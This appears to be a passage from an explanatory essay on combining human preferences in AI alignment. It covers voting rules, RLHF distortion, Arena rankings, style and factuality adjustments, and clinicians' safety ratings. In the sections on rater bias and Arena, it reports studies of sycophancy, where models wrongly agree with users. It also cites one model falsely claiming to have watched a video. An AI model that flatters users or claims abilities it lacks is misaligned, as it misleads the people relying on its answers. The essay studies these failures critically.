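
A small majority can also decide the whole result. If 51 out of 100 people support A, A gets a probability of 1, but if two of them switched to B, A would get 0. If A and B were the only options and the chatbot started with an even split, ordinary RLHF with $\beta$ at 1 would give A about 51% and B about 49%. Lotteries also don't fully solve the problem of copies. Exact copies do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the probabilities, however close they are to the original.

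Annotators can also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose A's 51 supporters see that B is about to win because of B′. If they claim to prefer B′ to B, B's average share falls from 0.745 to 0.49, B′ rises only to 0.50, and A wins with 0.51.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse two methods that remove this incentive, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. One is random dictatorship, in which a person drawn by lot decides. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's vote matters only if they are drawn, and then honesty gets them what they want. But the person drawn may have very unusual views. The other method holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face and counts only which side people take, so exaggerating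 doesn't help. But if the three friends voted on each pair of plans, the results would still form a cycle.

### Whether broad acceptability is a good aim

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority. That can be a reasonable aim. Suppose a company must choose its chatbot's default response to political questions. The chatbot could give an opinion (A), set out the main positions (B) or decline to discuss politics (B′). Of 100 people, 51 rank A over B over B′, and 49 rank B over B′ over A.

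The rankings are the same as before, but this time B seems to be the right choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 people rank A last. Everyone also prefers B to B′, which counts in B's favour now that B′ is a policy some people might seriously want. It didn't count when B′ was just a poor copy of B.

Rankings alone can't distinguish these two situations, so someone has to judge which options are real alternatives. The defence of Borda is therefore strongest when people have chosen the options deliberately, as in a consultation on three policies. It is weaker for training data, where the options are whatever a language model wrote. An evaluator can test how much the choice of options matters by merging similar answers, or leaving some out, and refitting the scores. If the remaining answers change order, the ranking depends on the list of options as well as on people's preferences.

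Critics also complain that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This is a real drawback for goldfish poems, where no compromise is needed because a chatbot can write a different poem for each reader. It matters less for a default that everyone must share, since a policy that half the users hate is a poor default even if the other half love it.

Borda also does not reliably protect minorities. With only two options, it is the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly more relevant answers, but some poorer students never learn how they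 could afford college.

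## Accounting for how much people care

The students who never hear about the Pell Grant lose far more than other users gain, but the vote counts don't measure this difference. Suppose 100 people choose between answers X and Y, with utility running from 0 to 1. X is worth 0.1 more than Y to 60 of them, and Y is worth 0.9 more than X to the other 40. X wins the vote 60 to 40, but choosing it gives its supporters only 6 more units of utility in total and gives the others 36 fewer, so Y produces more total welfare.

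Votes have this problem even when they all come from one person. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine comparing two models on three prompts. One model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly better answers on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each, and wins by two votes to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on which answer won can always find the model a person likes best.

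### Comparing one person with another

Adding up utilities assumes that 0.1 for one person is the same amount as 0.1 for another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. Ana's choices show which answer she prefers, but not whether her satisfaction is greater than Ben's. In 1938 Robbins retold a story in which an official explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins preferred to count everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, but thought no evidence could settle the dispute.

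John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does the same with a utility function of its own, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society's utility $W$ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

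$$W=a_1u_1+a_2u_2+\dots+a_nu_n.$$

An example with two people shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0, or the reverse. Each expects 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and an answer that is certain to give them 0.5 each. Society must be indifferent too. But society values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, so

$$W(0.5,\,0.5)=\tfrac12 W(1,0)+\tfrac12 W(0,1).$$

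Applying the same reasoning to other odds and outcomes rules out everything except weighted sums.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets a single dose of medicine seems fairer than handing it to Ana. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, a society that cares equally about Ana and Ben can't prefer the coin toss. Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure how well people's lives go, since they also reflect attitudes to risk.

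The theorem also leaves the weights open. If someone measures Ben's utility in units half as large, his numbers double, and his weight must halve to keep $W$ the same. The theorem doesn't determine which units make Ben's utility comparable with Ana's. Harsanyi thought people could judge this by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes.

Sen wanted social choice to use richer information than the rankings in Arrow's theorem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that supports this. The result shows that if utilities are comparable between people to some degree, a rule that maximises average utility becomes possible.

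Sen also argued that the comparisons needn't be exact. We can judge that the burning of Rome lowered the Romans' total welfare, even if Nero enjoyed it, without knowing precisely how to weigh his pleasure against a citizen's loss. Likewise, X gives more total welfare than Y only if a unit of utility for X's supporters counts more than six times as much as one for Y's supporters. Someone unsure whether the right ratio is one half or two can still choose Y.

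### What a win rate leaves out

Even if utilities are comparable, votes may not reveal their average. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. Someone who values X more than Y by $d$ picks X with probability $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. If one person voted on the same pair many times, their share of votes for X would therefore reveal $d$. The share of votes from a crowd doesn't reveal the crowd's average in the same way, as two populations show:

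| Population | Chance of picking X | Share of votes for X | Average utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours X by 0.405 | 60% | 60% | X by 0.405 |
| 75% favour X by 1.386; 25% favour Y by 6.907 | 80%; 0.1% | 60% | Y by 0.69 |

In the second population, X's share of the vote is $0.75\times0.80+0.25\times0.001\approx0.60$, but the average difference in utility is $0.75\times1.386-0.25\times6.907\approx-0.69$, which means Y is better on average. The strength of the minority's preference hardly affects the vote, because people who are already almost certain to pick Y can't become much more certain. If their preference were twice as strong, at 13.8, the average difference would be about $-2.4$, but X's share would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points.

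Halpern and colleagues note that this failure arises whenever the link between utility and choice is not linear. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that collecting one comparison each from more people doesn't help, because it gives a better estimate of the win rate, which is the wrong quantity.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

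A rule that can't always find the best option might still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a rule with a distortion of 3 achieves only a third of it for some population.

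They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. At $\eta=5$, people pick an answer worth 1 over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

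when there are many options, however many people vote. This is 1.08 at $\eta=1$, 2.5 at $\eta=5$ and 5.0 at $\eta=10$. It rises with $\eta$ because people who never waver reveal nothing about how much they care.

The proof uses a population whose votes split evenly between any two answers. At $\eta=5$, for example, suppose 32% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 68% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.2. Each pair of answers then splits the votes about 50 to 50, so the special answer can't be identified from the votes. Its average utility is 0.32, against 0.136 for any other answer. A rule that has to guess among many answers will nearly always miss the special one, and so get an average utility lower by a factor of about 2.4.

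Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. Its answers win at least half of their comparisons with any rival's on average, including those of the rival with the highest welfare. Standard RLHF can do worse. For large $\eta$, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Between $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without bound |
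| Nash learning | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |

Keeping a model close to its starting point hurts RLHF because the fit may be least accurate for the answers the model can give. In an example with three answers and $\eta=10$, 99 of every 100 people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the last person values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C is clearly best, but if the starting model almost never writes it, the limit on how far the model can move may keep it rare. In that case, the developers should prefer A, with an average utility of 0.099, to B, with 0.01.

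But suppose their data compare A and B with C 100 times as often as they compare A with B. A beats C about 0.5% of the time, and B beats C about 1% of the time because one person likes B a lot. The comparisons with C dominate the fit, so B gets a higher score than A and the chatbot learns to give B. Such a mismatch would be ruled out if the compared answers came from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

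They also apply their results to Arena, whose leaderboard relies on the same kind of fit. The top model could provide far less utility on average than a lower-ranked one, and they worry that showing some models more often makes this worse. Arena reweights votes, which should help with uneven pairings but can't restore the missing information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

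Distortion describes the worst case, and the ratio depends on what counts as zero utility. If every answer in the example with the special answer were worth one more unit to everyone, nobody's votes or gains would change, but the averages would be 1.32 and 1.136, a ratio of only 1.16.

Losses also look smaller in data from real people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on the comparisons alone, and measured welfare using the ratings of people held out of training. The simulated voters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which $D(\eta)$ is infinite. Yet Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was only 1.28. Having only four coffees and a limit on drift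 made large losses unlikely, so losses could be larger for chatbots.

Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12 on that measure, better than Nash learning, which had raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method scored 1.08. It learns a separate lottery over the coffees for each group, then serves each person a coffee drawn from a blend of their groups' lotteries. The method requires knowing which groups people belong to, and it helps most when members of a group want the same thing.

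### Learning more from each person

Asking the same person twice helps, because people with strong preferences rarely contradict themselves. Suppose everyone in the two populations above compares X and Y twice, and each person's two choices are independent. In the first population, 16% of people pick Y both times. In the second, 28% do, most of them from the quarter who care intensely, so repeating the comparison distinguishes the two populations.

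Two comparisons aren't always enough to rank models by average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number needed per person grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Their better methods use runs of identical choices. If someone picks X with probability $p$, then X is worth more to them than Y by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

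Since $p^k$ is the chance of picking X $k$ times in a row, an evaluator can estimate each term by looking for runs of that length. One version stops after a random number of comparisons and averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person in simulations. But all these methods assume that repeated choices are independent. Someone who remembers picking X may pick it again to be consistent, which makes a weak preference look strong.

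Comparisons of different answers can also help show how much people care. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, treat a person's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features and scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to one. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest total welfare, if evaluators can ask about any combination of features. This is consistent with the result about win rates, because the scaling supplies the missing information. Someone who cares little about the difference between X and Y must care more about something else, which comparisons of other answers can reveal. But the model can't represent people who care more about everything.

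Even in this model, one comparison per person can't show how unequally an answer's benefits are spread. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves the related result that, if the data doesn't record which annotator made which choice, a broad class of statistical methods can't recover how much the gap in value between two answers varies from person to person. Ge and colleagues show that, in their model, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and so is a single question that lets people say when their preference is strong.

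Asking people to pick the best of three answers reveals which tastes go together. Suppose a chatbot offers two museum plans and a beach plan for Lisbon, and people split evenly on every pair. If half of them love museums and like both museum plans, the other half will pick the beach plan from all three. If tastes for the three plans are unrelated, only a third will pick the beach plan. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify such correlations but pairwise comparisons can't. However, people have to read three answers, and their choice still doesn't record how strongly they preferred it.

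Response times are easier to collect, because a website can record them without asking anything. Echenique and colleagues use a model from psychology in which evidence accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. People with stronger preferences choose faster on average. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together identify average utility, even when voters are anonymous and each votes only once.

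In tests on simulated data and on choices between earlier and later payments, the method did as well as a version given the true threshold. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data they used. The method's weakness is that it uses the same threshold for everyone, so it would treat a cautious person's slowness as a sign of weak preference. With chatbots, an evaluator would also have to separate the time people spend deciding from the time they spend reading.

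The most direct approach is to ask people how much better one answer is than another. Ratings do this, but the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The participants reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than voting. One valued getting a proper answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, but a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at only 0.13.

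In 401 small trials, people also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on votes. In a full training run, the two methods matched people's choices about equally often, 51.6% of the time for amounts and 51.1% for votes. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7% for amounts and 52.8% for votes, so the amounts steered training towards the cases people cared about.

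But nobody paid, so the amounts may be unrealistic. A rich person might also offer more for a nicer phrase than a poor person could offer for vital advice. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which reduces the effect of wealth but hides real differences in how much people care overall. This matters less for serving a single developer's preferences, which was their purpose, than for weighing users against each other.

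Robbins's objection therefore still applies to all of these methods. Each puts people on a common scale by assuming that their choices are equally reliable, or that they have the same size of weights, decision threshold or spread of amounts. An evaluator can vary this assumption, for example by counting one group's utilities double, and check whether the ranking changes.

### Total, equal or worst-off

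Suppose an evaluator could measure every gap in utility perfectly. Two quite different situations would still fit the gaps in the opening example:

| | The 60 under X | The 60 under Y | The 40 under X | The 40 under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second situation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Y gives 30 more units in total than X in both situations. In the first, X treats everyone equally and Y leaves 60 people with nothing, so anyone who prioritises equality or the worst-off would choose X. In the second, X leaves 40 people with nothing and Y leaves nobody below 0.8, so Y is better for the total, for equality and for the worst-off. To help the worst-off, an evaluator has to know how well off people are, as well as how much they would gain.

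Some measures fall between these aims. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first answer. Ge and colleagues consider subtracting an inequality penalty, $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, from the average. In the first situation above, Y wins if $\alpha$ is below about 0.61 and X wins if it is higher, but measuring people's utilities cannot determine what $\alpha$ should be.

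Harsanyi defended total welfare by asking what you would choose if you were equally likely to be any of the people affected. In the first situation, Y offers a 40% chance of 1, which has a higher expected utility than a certain 0.1. The philosopher John Rawls replied that people choosing the basic rules of their society shouldn't gamble with their whole lives, and should make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls's caution seems excessive for poems about goldfish, but more reasonable when a chatbot's default determines whether poor students learn about financial aid. A survey could show how many people favour each aim, but an evaluator who used it to choose between them would first need a rule for combining the answers.

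## Checking whether preferred answers are true and safe

People can care strongly about an answer and still be wrong about whether it is true. When a question has a correct answer, an evaluator can check how often voting produces it. In the 1785 work that described voting cycles, Condorcet also worked out when adding voters makes the correct answer more likely to win.

### When more votes help

Suppose 101 people choose between two answers about a drug interaction, only one of which is right. If each person picks the right one with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

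$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

If 101 people vote independently and each is right with probability $p=0.55$, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises above 99.9%. But at $p=0.45$, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. This result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, gives a reason to trust large numbers of votes only if the typical voter is right more often than not.

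Even when voters are right more than half the time on average, adding more of them may not make the majority reliable. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on four fifths of questions and 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the rest involve a popular myth. Their average is 55%, but a majority vote of 101 people gets only about 78% of the questions right. No number of voters can raise this above 80%, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the remaining fifth.

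Arena collects one vote per prompt, so no single answer there is judged by a group. Condorcet's jury theorem matters when the site compares two models over many prompts. If one model is usually more accurate but voters pick the other 55% of the time, more votes will only make it more certain that the less accurate model ranks higher.

### What sways raters

By 2023 there was good evidence that raters share some errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of AI-written texts and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, probably because they are harder to spot than refusals.

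The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers' checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing. But the experiment changed the tone deliberately, so it gives better evidence than a correlation would.

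Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

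In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each pair of answers, five crowdworkers chose between one that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgments as one remedy. By Condorcet's arithmetic, this makes the majority more likely to choose the correction when most raters see through the misconception, but less likely when most do not.

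Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In 12,759 comparisons from Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct. It was widest, at 23.4 points, for invalid claims about morals and relationships, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. That last figure may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons and this one may have had few more than that.

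In Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by annotators from five countries, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. How much people prefer flattery therefore seems to depend on who votes and what the task is.

### Adjusting for style

Long answers also tend to win. In August 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena tried to remove this advantage from its scores, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds four surface features to the Bradley–Terry fit: length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The log-odds that A beats B then depend on these features as well as on the gap between the two strengths, $\beta_A-\beta_B$:

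$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4.$$

Each $z$ measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The program estimates the strengths and the $\gamma$s together. For length, $z_1$ is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. A 20-word difference therefore produces a much larger $z_1$ when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520.

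Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. An answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, equivalent to a 43-point lead on the leaderboard. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, it would normally be 70 points ahead. But if A's answers are always one unit longer, the adjusted fit attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A 27 points ahead.

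The adjustment lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In 2025 Arena added emoji and emotional tone to the features it adjusts for. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and models with a cheerful style, such as Grok 3, dropped in the rankings after this change.

Adjusting a ranking for length and layout does not check whether the answers are true. LMSYS acknowledges that the adjustment can take away credit a model deserves, as when its answers are longer because it works through the steps and gets the right result. The adjustment also does nothing when two answers have the same length and layout but one of them invents a court case. It is best at showing that a ranking depends on presentation. Someone has to check the answers for errors to find out whether voters notice them.

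### How much voters value accuracy

In their study of users' tastes in Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues had GLM 5.2, a language model, score both answers in every comparison from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run, while 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim. When the two scores differed, the higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time, counting ties as half-wins. The voters were thus somewhat like Condorcet's jurors in being right a little more often than not.

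More accurate answers may also be longer or better written, so the researchers fitted a choice model to separate these influences. For user $i$, the value of an answer with accuracy score $s$ is

$$V_i=-\beta_i\,L(s)+\text{style}_i+\text{model}_i.$$

$L(s)$ is the loss from falling short of a perfect score, and the fit allows some steps down the scale to add more loss than others. $\beta_i$ is how much user $i$ minds inaccuracy. The style term covers 13 features, including length, tables, emoji and links, and the model term covers anything else that makes a particular model appealing. Users differ in their tastes for these too. The chance of picking one answer over another depends on the difference between their values, as in Bradley–Terry. Voters may also reject both answers, which the statistical model treats as a third option.

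For an average user and an average prompt, the estimates imply the following:

| Two answers that differ only in this respect | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| A table against no table | 54% |

Accuracy had the largest effect of any attribute, but mostly because people reject answers that are badly wrong. A one-standard-deviation increase in length affects their choice more than the difference between a flawless answer and one with a minor error. By these estimates, a longer answer with an accuracy score of 7 would narrowly beat a shorter one with a score of 10. Accuracy also had less effect on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers usually win.

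The study estimates that 16% of users give accuracy no weight when they vote. Some of these users may care about accuracy but be unable to spot mistakes because they asked about an unfamiliar subject. The estimate also assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well. A model with three types of user fits better still, with 35% of users giving accuracy almost no weight and 17% giving it more than five times the average weight. In all three models, users differ greatly in how closely their votes track accuracy.

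These differences partly explain why personalisation helps. The answers picked for each user and request won 65% of simulated comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although they often came from weaker models. The chosen models averaged 63 on an index of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin and colleagues conclude that benchmark rankings leave out some of what users value.

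The users did not necessarily get less accurate answers. Differences between models explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest is variation among answers from the same model, so a weaker model's answer to a particular question may well be more accurate. The study's treatment of links is a better reason for worry. Some users like links very much and presumably want them to lead to real sources, but the choice model counts a link as valuable whether or not it works. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro about each simulated user's tastes instead of switching models, it won 68% of the time, but only 61% if links were worth nothing.

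Personalisation can affect the truth of answers more directly if the model learns who the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised the rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user by about seven percentage points. By contrast, Fradkin and colleagues' instructions covered only style, such as brevity or tables, and changes in accuracy contributed little to their gains.

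The model that judged accuracy saw only the prompt and the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked a sample. When neither model scored the two answers equally, they agreed on which was better 84% of the time, but they often disagreed about middling scores. Random errors in these scores would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do. Errors shared by voters and the judge could have the opposite effect, because if a confident falsehood fools both, the study counts that vote as a vote for accuracy.

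### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional ranking that checks claims against the web. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and breaks each answer into claims. It keeps objective claims that can be verified online, such as a president's age, and drops opinions and fiction. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

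The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false, so a model never loses on factuality by saying "I don't know". If neither answer makes a checkable claim, the comparison counts only towards preference.

Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result. Apart from a small technical term, it chooses the scores that minimise

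$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores predict the votes or the factuality results. The weight $w$ is 25% by default, and users can't change it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains this as a balance. At 25%, a careless model can't reach the top, but neither can a model that avoids mistakes by saying almost nothing. This is a judgment about what matters, which no quantity of votes or claims could settle.

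The first version covered more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. On the text board, answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of claims were true. If false claims were distributed at random, about half the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

When factuality was turned on, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Muse Spark 1.1 had been one of the most popular models on the site. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena data, lists it in fifth place on 23 July. Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual.

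Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, while Fradkin and colleagues found that voters value accuracy most. Both can be true because voters mainly punish answers that are badly wrong, which leading models seldom write. The difference between leading models is how often they get a detail wrong, and those errors have little effect on votes.

Averaging claims treats them all as equally important, so a dangerous answer can score higher than a safe one. Suppose one answer makes ten claims about a medicine, of which nine are true and one recommends a tenfold overdose. Another makes five claims, of which four are true and one gives the wrong date for the drug's approval. The first answer scores 90% for factuality and the second 80%. Arena calls its own checking "very pedantic". An evaluator should also ask which models do the checking, because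 Arena found that AI judges favour their own answers.

### Clinicians' votes on medical answers

Expert voters should be able to notice a dangerous error such as an overdose, but the models they prefer are not necessarily safe. In *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues studied 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians used a platform called MOOVE to compare answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written which. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for content that was unsafe, misleading or inadequate. Models that the clinicians often preferred still received many negative scores.

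A fuller version of the study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), raises the number of preferences to 26,804. The clinicians' favourite model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, yet 18.0% of its ratings for harmlessness were negative. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in second place, was 7.2%. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference scores and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table.)

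Comparing models this way is risky because they didn't all face the same cases. Some had to read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity, and clinicians judged 90% of those answers inaccurate or harmful, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model could therefore look dangerous because it was given more electrocardiograms. The variation between specialties also matters to hospitals, since one that chose a model by its overall rank could end up using it for a task it can't do.

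The clinicians' individual votes look much better. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician rated both answers and then chose between them. The chosen answer had the lower harmlessness rating in 4.0% of cases and the lower accuracy rating in 2.1%. The harmlessness ratings were equal in another 42%, so when clinicians rated one answer safer than the other, they chose it about 93% of the time.

Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety, partly because 46% of votes went to an answer that was no safer than the other. But in nearly all of those cases the two answers were equally safe, so the clinician could only choose on other grounds. The paper also reports that length, clarity and completeness, which it calls surface features, predict votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness do. Completeness is more than a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a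 warning sign can kill someone.

The better argument for their conclusion is that preference scores are only relative. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins. Elhassan and colleagues also built an adjusted ranking that reversed any vote for an answer the same clinician had rated less accurate or more harmful. This corrects the few contradictory votes but can't show that both answers were bad. To show that, evaluators have to report how often each model's answers fail, separately from how often they win.

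The ratings aren't a fully independent check on the votes either, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect in crowdworkers, who reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under the wrong question, although its facts were the same. Clinicians also disagree about safety. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that clinicians on the same platform agreed about which answer was safer with a kappa of 0.306, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also don't measure what happened to patients.

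### When voters can check an answer

A careful reader can spot some errors without knowing the subject. One Arena user asked when China holds its college entrance exam. The answer gave the last weekend of June, then contradicted this by listing 7 and 8 June as the dates for two recent years.

Other errors take a little effort to find. Another user asked when in a video a certain baseball player comes up to bat, and the model claimed to have watched it and answered 15:48. The user could check this by opening the video, just as a programmer can check code by running it. Voters may not check before they vote, since Arena gives them no reason to. An evaluator who wants informed votes can pay people to run the code or follow the links first, and see how many change their minds.

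Voters are least useful when checking an answer would take expertise or hours of research. In Arena's data, the least factual answers were about law and government. A tenant who reads a confident summary of eviction law has little chance of noticing that a deadline is wrong, and polling a thousand tenants would barely improve the odds. An evaluator needs lawyers or a search of the statutes to check such an answer. Even experts can't check a prediction, such as whether a treatment plan will suit a particular patient, until the patient has followed the plan.

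To find out which case applies, an evaluator can take a sample of votes on one subject, use specialists or search tools to establish which answer was more accurate, and count how often voters chose it. About 400 votes with a clear right answer are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points. Each subject needs its own count, because voters who judge answers about recipes well may judge answers about pensions badly. More votes will help if the rate is well above one half, but if it is below, they would only make the wrong answer look more certain, and the evaluator should stop using votes to judge accuracy.

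## Checking whether preferred answers help people

An answer can be accurate without helping the person who asked. A student who wants to learn algebra may copy down a correct solution without understanding it. To find out whether preferred answers help, an evaluator needs an outcome measure, which is a record of what happened after people used an answer, such as whether they passed an algebra exam.

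In the basic experiment, people see two answers and say which they prefer. The evaluator then gives each person one of the two at random, regardless of preference, and records how well they do. Random assignment is needed because people who prefer different answers may differ in other ways. If students simply received what they chose, and keen students chose hints while the rest chose full solutions, the students with hints would do better in the exam even if the hints taught them nothing.

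About half of the participants end up with the answer they preferred, so the evaluator can compare their average outcome with everyone else's:

$$V=\bar{Y}_{\text{preferred}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{other}}.$$

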